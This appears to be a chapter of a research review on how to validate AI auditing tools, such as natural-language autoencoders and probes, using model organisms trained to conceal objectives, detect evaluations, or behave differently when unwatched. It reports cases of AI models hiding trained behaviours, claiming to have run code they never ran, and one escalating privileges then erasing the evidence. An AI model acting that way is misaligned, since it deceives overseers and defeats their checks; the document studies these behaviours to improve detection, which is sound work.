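None of these methods provides a known answer about whether a model believes it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep using the symbol without mentioning it or evaluations in its written reasoning. The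 symbol gives each prompt its own label, unlike a secret-word model, which has the same label in every conversation.

The symbol's frequency depends on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. When the model was told that it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark the researchers tried. But in two tests where the model acts as an agent with tools, the symbol was rare even when the model was told it was being evaluated, so its absence there means little.

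The label also covers only part of what auditors want to detect. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had called test questions (rank correlation 0.42). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.09) for prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. The organism therefore mostly marks prompts that look like test questions, but an auditor running a blackmail scenario needs to know whether the model suspects that its behaviour is being tested.

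Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to test linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. They built every tool on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. These are the AUROC scores for the best version of each tool, reading the activation just before the model starts to reason:

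| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 lens measures and 18 oracle measures after seeing the results. The BBH row is especially suspect because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. Anyone building test cases should check for such cues before concluding that a tool reads a belief.

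Low scores could mean that the tools missed a belief that was present, or that the symbol is an imperfect record of that belief. The model might also recognise some evaluations only after it starts reasoning, although the probes mostly did worse at later tokens. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is a reliable detector yet, and that conclusion is fair for this label.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

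The closest published test to the concealed-objective example is an audit of a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. For this test, researchers invented an Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. They trained Haiku on documents about the paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Haiku also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general motive as well as the 47 specific behaviors.

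Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published work on this organism. They varied the agent's tools and its access to the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented fact about reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the first-stage data. Those agents typically searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

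This is a real improvement on a hard task, although the NLA-equipped agents still failed at least 85% of the time. It is much weaker evidence about error rates in general, because every run investigated the same organism. More runs would give a more precise figure for that organism but no information about others. The audit also included no clean model, so it can't measure how often an agent with an NLA would falsely flag one.

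The grading also leaves some doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two authors had adjusted until its grades agreed with their own on 22 reports. Agreement on the reports used for tuning isn't an independent check. The authors also added a rule giving more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had good reason, since the earlier grader undervalued such evidence, but the rule favours tools that supply it.

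A more important question is where the NLA's knowledge came from. Its training text contained none of the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the organism, which had already learned about the Oxford paper. The verbalizer could therefore have mentioned the paper from its own memory, whatever activation it received. Li and colleagues had found exactly this fault in an earlier verbalizer, which attributed facts it had learned itself to a target that had never seen them. (A copy of a concealing model might also inherit its habit of concealment.)

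One piece of counterevidence is that the verbalizer mentioned reward-model bias most often at the token that opens the model's turn, where earlier research had also found features for the concept. Researchers could settle the question by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and counting how often it still mentions reward-model biases.

### Public collections of test models

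Developers can use existing model organisms instead of building every one themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

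An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they slightly reduced the agent's success. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

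Results can also change greatly with how a tool is implemented. One of the original tools, which added an "honesty" vector to the target's activations, reduced the agent's success. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new version that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The new version changed both the steering method and the data used to build the vector. It may do less well on the conversation-trained models, which were harder to audit in the original study.

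AuditBench measures only sensitivity. All its models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent can submit ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so wrong guesses aren't penalised. This is a serious omission when evaluating a tool like honesty steering, because Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. To measure a false positive rate, a developer has to add models with no hidden behaviour.

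Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a benchmark for activation oracles. Its tasks include naming a secret word, detecting sycophancy and explaining why a model is about to change course. Their improved oracle scored 0.435 overall, compared with 0.244 for the original, on a scale where 0 is chance. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%. They warn that the judge models are unreliable on open-ended answers. The overall score also averages over very different tasks, so it isn't an error rate for any particular claim.

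### Checking that the organism is what its label says

Training a model to have a property does not guarantee that the model will have it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour clearly enough, compared with ordinary Qwen, to meet a threshold set in advance. If a developer had used all 13 as positive cases, a tool that correctly found nothing in the other six might have appeared to fail on them.

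Training can also change more than the intended behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend measuring how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, whether the model has kept its general knowledge and conversational ability, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original model. They applied these checks to 80 published organisms with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, the organisms kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.

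### Are implanted properties easier to find?

The main objection to model organisms is that success on them may not carry over to properties that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely and harder to read.

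Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that, with few exceptions, the models showed a given quirk about equally often. Even so, activation oracles and three other tools found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others.

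In one method, the researchers mixed the quirk into the data from a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a real model would acquire an unwanted behavior, and these quirks were often harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models trained to imitate another model organism's conversations. These results support the objection, although they come from models with about a billion parameters and quirks that nobody needed to hide.

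Wang and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into likely next words. Across 19 of the Szablewski organisms, the lens revealed more about the quirk when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Overly aggressive training may therefore make a property harder to read by damaging the model. The evidence is only correlational, but it means a developer can't assume that sensitivity on organisms is an upper limit on sensitivity in real audits.

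Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces models that best resemble a future model with a real problem. In the hypothetical example, the developer should report results separately for each of the three training methods. If the pipeline finds objectives instilled by one method and misses those instilled by the others, a single average would hide the most useful result. If it misses most of the objectives in undamaged organisms of all three kinds, the developer has little reason to expect it to find natural ones.

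Developers can also look for hidden behaviours that nobody implanted. Kane and colleagues used two such behaviours. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of some conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. The negative cases are less certain because, although a large search had found no prompts that made Qwen lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, such prompts might still exist.

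Kane and colleagues checked these labels with a different method. They trained Qwen on examples of each behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change, reasoning that a model quickly picks up a behaviour it already has. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% as much fabricated code execution as training all of them. The figure was zero for anger and hard drugs. This agreement between the two methods makes the labels more believable.

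Natural cases are also biased, because researchers know only about behaviours that have already shown up in a model's output, which excludes any objective a model has never revealed. None of these collections contains a model that developed an objective by itself and conceals it strategically. The AuditBench models deny their behaviours because researchers trained them to, and a tool that works on these models might not work on one that conceals its objective strategically.

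### Why clean models need matching training

The negative cases need as much care as the positive ones. Suppose the developer in the example compared the 60 organisms with 120 copies of the original model. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations, so a tool that detected only those traces would separate the two groups perfectly. It would also flag any model a customer had fine-tuned to draft contracts. The clean models therefore need the same amount and type of training as the organisms, including the training against confession, with only the property in question left out.

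Kane and colleagues built five pairs in this way. In one pair, the organism stops warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions indicate that nobody will review the reply, while the control always gives the warning. They then tried ten prompting tricks to expose the hidden behaviours, sampling 100 responses per trick from each model. The organisms and their controls showed the behaviours at indistinguishable rates. A tool that can tell such a pair apart has probably found something that these tricks don't reveal.

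Their AuditBench comparison is weaker because the control was ordinary Qwen3-14B, which had none of the extra training. Some of the difference they measured could be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

Even a well-matched control may have quirks of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an investigator could find a real problem and still be marked wrong because it wasn't the implanted one. The developer should run the same behavioural tests on the controls as on the model organisms and decide beforehand what to do with a control that fails.

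The example has two kinds of control because each rules out a different shortcut. If a pipeline flags the controls that have no objective, it is probably reacting to the fine-tuning or to the practised denials. If it flags only the controls that admit their objective, it can detect objectives but can't tell whether a model is concealing them.

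## Gathering evidence where no answer is known

Even with a perfect collection of model organisms, an auditor would not know what an ordinary model believed in a particular conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that anyone who labels claims about such beliefs true or false has either solved the problem of finding out what a model knows or assumed that it is solved. But these claims usually imply something researchers can observe, such as how the tool's readings or the model's behaviour should change under different conditions.

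### Changing what the model has reason to believe

A tool that detects a model's suspicion that it is being tested should report that suspicion more often when the model has more reason to suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in three ways with the NLA for Opus 4.6, each time flagging a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test.

They first compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with real use. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The real-use transcripts came from Claude Code, ordinary user conversations, and traffic flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round safeguards, which can resemble safety tests. The measure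 flagged few of these controls. It flagged two of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, and the researchers treated that 4% as an approximate noise level. An estimate from 50 transcripts is imprecise, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence by itself.

They then ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Adding this difference to the model's activations at every layer raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This held even for two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model voiced no suspicion. In data from the earlier audit of Opus 4.6, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the NLA readings and open suspicion on three alignment evaluations. Six others started near zero and had little room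 to fall.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA question that listed laboratory measurements and four lettered options became a message from a chemist asking which compound they had just made. Readings were the same or lower on the rewritten prompts in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise.

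These results are evidence that the readings change in the right direction, but not that their level is accurate. Suppose more realistic prompts cut the share of transcripts in which a model suspects a test from 50% to 10%. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag 46% of transcripts before the change and 11% after it. A tool with a sensitivity of 20% and the same false positive rate would flag 11% and then 4%. Both rates fall as predicted, even though the second tool misses 80% of the transcripts in which the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model said it suspected a test, so the measure's level there was almost certainly too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions, and they call the rule of one explanation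 in 50 arbitrary.

It is also unclear which property the readings followed. Šekrst and Geld object that all three changes would have the same effect on a state that encoded only the artificiality of the prompt or the formatting of a benchmark. Some of the explanations that counted as test awareness fit this objection well, such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". A state could encode a question's resemblance to a benchmark without encoding that the model is being tested.

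In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from messages people had sent to a chatbot. She then had another model rewrite the chatbot messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, but none of the prompts in a set of conversational test questions. Giving the messages an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe had learned the layout.

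When Devbunova trained the probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. These results may overstate the improvement, because the conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues, which the probe could have learned to recognise.

An NLA doesn't train on examples labelled as tests or real use, so it has less chance to learn this shortcut. But the realism edits changed both the layout and the plausibility of the prompts, so they can't show which change lowered the readings. Researchers would learn more by also rewriting real user messages as exam questions. If the readings rose on the rewritten messages, layout would be a likely cause.

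Šekrst and Geld cite the precedent of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts watched him and was satisfied. Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Testing him on harder sums would not have revealed this, since he would have answered correctly whether he was doing arithmetic or reading cues.

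The steering experiment has a different weakness. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may simply have described the vector, much as it describes other injected concepts. The choice of vector also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that directions built from prompts announcing an evaluation rank models differently depending on how the prompts are worded. A steering result is more convincing if it holds for vectors from several such prompts.

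Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it had not put together at the time, and because a deceptive model may lie. These are good reasons not to rely on the question alone, but they don't show that the NLA's answer is right.

### Checking a reading by another method

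Sometimes a reading implies something researchers can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's explanations named each language. The explanations named the language the model was about to use well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A tool that mentioned foreign languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

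In the Russian case, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to cause the switch. The explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found the faulty training examples, which paired English prompts with foreign-language replies.

The training data supports an explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't confirm every claim in the NLA's output, such as the claim that the model believed this user was a native Russian speaker. A model trained on such data might form that belief, or it might just learn that certain English phrasings precede Russian replies.

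In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and was drawing on that stored answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model processed the original problem. The model's answer depended on both the stored result and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored one. This is good evidence for the NLA's explanation of where the number came from.

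The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That is plausible, but the graph they describe traces only the two numbers. This second method therefore confirmed the claim about arithmetic without testing the claim about intent, which an auditor would care about more.

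Successful cases like these can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a tool identifies the right cause one time in ten, and a team follows up 30 of its readings. The team can expect about three confirmations. If it publishes only those three as case studies, readers will see three successes and no failures. This can happen without dishonesty, because a hypothesis that led nowhere rarely makes an interesting case study.

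Even a complete record would still be selective, because researchers can confirm only the kinds of claim that another method can check. Šekrst and Geld observe that Anthropic's advice to treat readings as hypotheses and verify them is soundest for explaining ordinary behaviour, where auditors need it least. In one case that Bazzani and Mossing mention, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers can confirm the deletion from a log, but they have no comparable record of the model's motive.

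A team can deal with the first kind of selection by writing down, before it looks, which readings it will check and what would count as confirmation. The share confirmed would then be a real success rate for claims of that kind, though not for claims about beliefs.

### Editing the explanation

A claim about a step in a model's processing predicts what will happen if someone changes that step. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

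The reconstructor in an NLA allows a similar test using ordinary words. In the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, the NLA's explanation at the end of the first line predicted a rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, AR, and took the difference:

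Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added this difference to the model's activation, h, at that token:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the activation. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

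Fully replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The replacement may therefore have failed on Opus because its plan is mainly at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

A vector made from text full of mice may simply make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's explanations did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations for the token at the end of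 the formula, averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the vector worked better than a random one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point to a weaker reading. Because the vector carries the meaning of the edit, the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The result would then show only that the altered state affects the choice, and that state could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

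A useful control would be to make the same edit to an explanation of an activation that encodes nothing about rewards. If the resulting vector changed the model's answers just as much, the effect would come from how the reconstructor turns words into vectors, and it would not be evidence that the original explanation was true. A successful edit also doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is true. The rhyme edit worked even though the same text quoted a header that didn't exist.

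The reward experiment is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The rule was also in the prompt, so anyone could have guessed what the model believed about it without an NLA.

### Estimating error rates from two imperfect tools

None of these methods gives an error rate, but a method from medical statistics does, under strong assumptions. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests for a disease when neither is accurate enough to serve as an answer key for the other. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations, and the disease must be more common in one population than in the other.

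Suppose the two tests are an NLA pipeline and a probe, and the "disease" is test awareness. In a given population, let p be the share of transcripts in which the model is aware of being tested. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of the NLA and the probe, and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. Then:

P(NLA flags) = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·f₁

P(probe flags) = p·s₂ + (1 − p)·f₂

P(both flag) = p·s₁·s₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂

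One population gives three observed rates for five unknowns, which isn't enough. A second population adds three more observed rates but only one more unknown, its own value of p, so there are now six observed rates for six unknowns.

The calculation rests on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle* states. The property must be more common in one population than in the other. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The tests must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. For example, among transcripts where the model is unaware, a false alarm from the NLA must not make one from the probe more likely. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove that under these conditions the six rates uniquely determine the six unknowns, as long as each test flags true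 cases more often than false ones.

Here are invented results for 1,000 evaluation transcripts and 1,000 transcripts of real use:

| | Evaluations | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 344 | 74 |
| Only the NLA flags | 176 | 96 |
| Only the probe flags | 156 | 176 |
| Neither flags | 324 | 654 |

The NLA flags 52% of evaluation transcripts and 17% of transcripts from real use, and the probe flags 50% and 25%. If the tools flagged transcripts independently, their flags would overlap on 0.52 × 0.50 = 26% of the evaluation transcripts. They overlap on 34.4%, an excess of 0.084. In real use they overlap on 7.4%, compared with 0.17 × 0.25 = 4.25% under independence, an excess of 0.0315. From the three equations, the excess equals (s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂)·p(1 − p).

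The differences between the populations give the rest. The NLA's flag rate differs by 0.35, which equals (s₁ − f₁) times the difference in p. The probe's differs by 0.25, which equals (s₂ − f₂) times the same difference. Multiplying the two gives 0.0875, and dividing each excess by this product removes the error rates. With p for evaluations and q for real use:

p(1 − p)/(p − q)² = 0.084/0.0875 = 0.96

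q(1 − q)/(p − q)² = 0.0315/0.0875 = 0.36

The solution is p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, so s₁ − f₁ is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, and f₁ is 0.52 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10. The NLA therefore has a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. The same steps give the probe a false positive rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 70%. A mirror-image solution, p = 0.4 and q = 0.9, also fits, but it would mean both tools flag unaware transcripts more often than aware ones. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming the standard test does better than chance.

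Their own example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated false negative rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by laboratory culture, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study.

### When both tools make the same mistakes

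Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests have more closely related bases, as do two tools that read the same model's activations. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, and an activation oracle may too. If the chosen layer doesn't encode a belief, every tool that reads that layer will miss it. If a prompt only looks like a benchmark, a probe and an NLA may both respond to its appearance.

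Suppose the tools in the example have exactly the error rates calculated above, but sometimes raise the same false alarms. On transcripts where the model is unaware, both now flag 5%, where independence would give 2%. This moves only 12 evaluation transcripts and 27 real ones into the "both flag" row. The calculation then gives these estimates:

| | True value | Estimate with shared false alarms |
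|---|---|---|
| NLA false positive rate | 10% | 4% |
| Probe false positive rate | 20% | 16% |
| NLA sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Probe sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Awareness in evaluations | 60% | 63% |
| Awareness in real use | 10% | 17% |

The method treats agreement as a sign that the model is aware, so it counts some shared false alarms as correct detections. This makes the NLA appear to raise fewer than half as many false alarms as it does. The developer could not detect this error from the data, because six unknowns can fit six observations perfectly.

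The result can be worse if both tools detect the wrong property. With the original counts, suppose the tools respond only to whether a prompt looks like a benchmark, as 600 of the evaluation prompts do. The model believes it is being tested in half of those 600 and in none of the other 400. The NLA flags 80% of the 300 benchmark-like transcripts without the belief and 10% of the 400 others, so its false positive rate for the belief is 280 out of 700, or 40%. The calculation still returns 10%, which is the false positive rate for detecting benchmark-like prompts.

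Statisticians know this weakness well. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, a 2007 article on the version with three tests, concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. The article's formulas calculate accuracy entirely from associations between test results, so any association that has another cause distorts the estimates.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, used simulations to measure the error caused by wrongly assuming that tests are independent. They generated results for four tests, two of which tended to detect or miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and prevalence. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two linked tests by about nine percentage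 points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Standard checks of fit identified the linked pair only 10 to 12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50 to 65% of the time.

More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but someone has to specify which tests share them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference. It cites studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different accuracy estimates. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports promising though variable results when the researchers specified which tests were linked. When the model had to find complex links itself, the calculation often failed to converge.

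Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they had five tests, including one that was independent of the others, whereas an auditor with two activation readers has no independent test. A behavioural test would complement an NLA better than a second activation reader would, although the NLA and the behavioural test might both still respond to superficial features of the prompt.

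Auditors who investigate only the transcripts on which two tools disagree save effort, but they miss every mistake the tools share. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that the medical version of this shortcut gives biased results.

### Which evidence counts for most

The strongest evidence for a particular reading is confirmation from an independent method that could have contradicted it. The faulty training examples and the attribution graph both meet that condition. Editing the explanation provides the next strongest evidence. Unlike a correlation, it can show that the state the explanation refers to affects what the model does, but it doesn't show that the state is a belief.

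Changing the conditions ranks third as evidence about a single reading, because it tests the measure across many transcripts and can't show which ones the tool read correctly. It is still the best first test of a new tool, since a measure that doesn't change when it should isn't worth checking further. It would rank higher if the researchers separated the belief from everything that usually accompanies it, as Devbunova tried to do with format.

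Agreement between two tools comes last, even though it is the only method here that produces an error rate, because that rate depends on an assumption that tools reading the same activations probably violate. A developer could still vary the assumption to show how much the rate changes. With the second set of counts in the example, the NLA's false positive rate is 4% if the tools share no errors and 10% if both flag the same 5% of unaware transcripts. Reporting both figures would be more honest than reporting only one, but neither could replace a test on cases with known answers.

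## Running a blind study of the tool and its users

A developer who has a written claim and a set of models with known answers can run a black-box study. In the concealed-objective example, the set has 60 models that conceal an objective and 120 controls that don't. The pipeline flags models automatically, but a customer is unlikely to act on a flag alone. Suppose an auditor reads the explanations behind each result and gives a verdict of "concealed objective", "none" or "cannot tell". The study should record the pipeline's result and the auditor's verdict separately, because the auditor may correct some of the pipeline's mistakes and make new ones.

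### Setting up the study

The developer first freezes the pipeline by fixing the exact versions of the NLA and the judge model, the 100 prompts, the layer and token, the threshold of five explanations, and the instructions for auditors. If another company hosts the judge model and updates it halfway through, the two halves of the study will have tested different pipelines. If the developer repairs a fault after seeing some results, the repaired pipeline needs new test cases.

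The developer then writes down how they will analyse the results. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues point out in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) that drug regulators expect such a plan, including a procedure for missing data, before a clinical trial starts. The plan should also state how many cases the study needs, which none of the 28 firearm studies they reviewed had calculated. In the example, the number of different objectives matters as well as the number of models, because three models with the same objective will probably give similar results.

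An outside organisation with no stake in the result should hold the answers. It gives each model a random code and removes anything that might identify it, such as file dates and training settings. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar practice at the crime laboratory in Houston, which tests its own firearm examiners. Staff mark the test bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see. The laboratory had to discard 12 comparisons because someone had forgotten the ink or it had rubbed off, so a second copy of the answers is worth keeping.

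Auditors shouldn't know how many of their cases are positive, since this can change how much evidence they want before giving a verdict. The matched controls make that number harder to hide. Each objective in the example has nine models: three that conceal it, three controls that lack it and three controls that disclose it. An auditor who saw several of the nine could compare them, or recognise an objective they had already found.

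A human auditor should therefore see only one model from each group of nine. Each auditor then examines 20 models, and nine auditors can cover all 180 once. If the outside organisation assigns the models at random, each auditor will usually get between three and eleven that conceal an objective. An AI auditor can examine all 180 if it starts every case with no memory of the others.

Each model needs verdicts from at least two auditors who can't see each other's work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) warns that a second examiner who knows the first one's answer tends to reinforce mistakes instead of catching them. A separate group of auditors should examine the same models without the NLA to test whether it improves the verdicts.

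The cases also have to be hard enough to reveal differences between auditors. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells tests to crime laboratories, usually reports error rates of 1% or less on its firearms tests, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In a 2023 test, however, none of the four bullets came from the gun that examiners were comparing them with. One was easy to rule out, but examiners wrongly matched the other three 19% of the time.

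The examiners' professional association investigated and ruled out a mix-up of samples. It found that expectations or irrelevant information had influenced some of the examiners who made false matches. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed. Instructions for auditors should therefore explain when to answer "cannot tell", preferably with examples.

The study's records must include every assigned case, even those without a verdict. An AI auditor may run out of budget or refuse to continue, and a human may give up on a long transcript. Finally, the developer publishes all the outputs and verdicts, marking unfinished cases, so that others can repeat the analysis. Future AI auditors may train on this material, so the next study will need some new models.

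### What went wrong in studies of firearm examiners

Cuellar and colleagues concluded that the flaws in all 28 firearm studies were "so grave that they render the studies invalid". They claim that nobody knows how often examiners are wrong, not that examiners are usually wrong.

One flaw was the choice of participants. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every black-box study they knew of relied on volunteers. They say the FBI study, with 173 participants, also had entry requirements, including membership of the professional association and a job in an accredited public laboratory. Of 60 firearm experts they looked up in a legal database, only 38% were both members and publicly employed. The 60 were not a random sample either, but the study would probably have turned away many of the people who testify in court.

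*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, which reports the FBI study, describes broader recruitment that excluded only the self-employed. It accepts that the volunteers were a convenience sample but argues that there is no empirical basis for assuming they perform better than other examiners. But there is also no good basis for assuming they perform equally well, and a study meant to give an error rate for a whole profession has to show that its participants resemble the profession.

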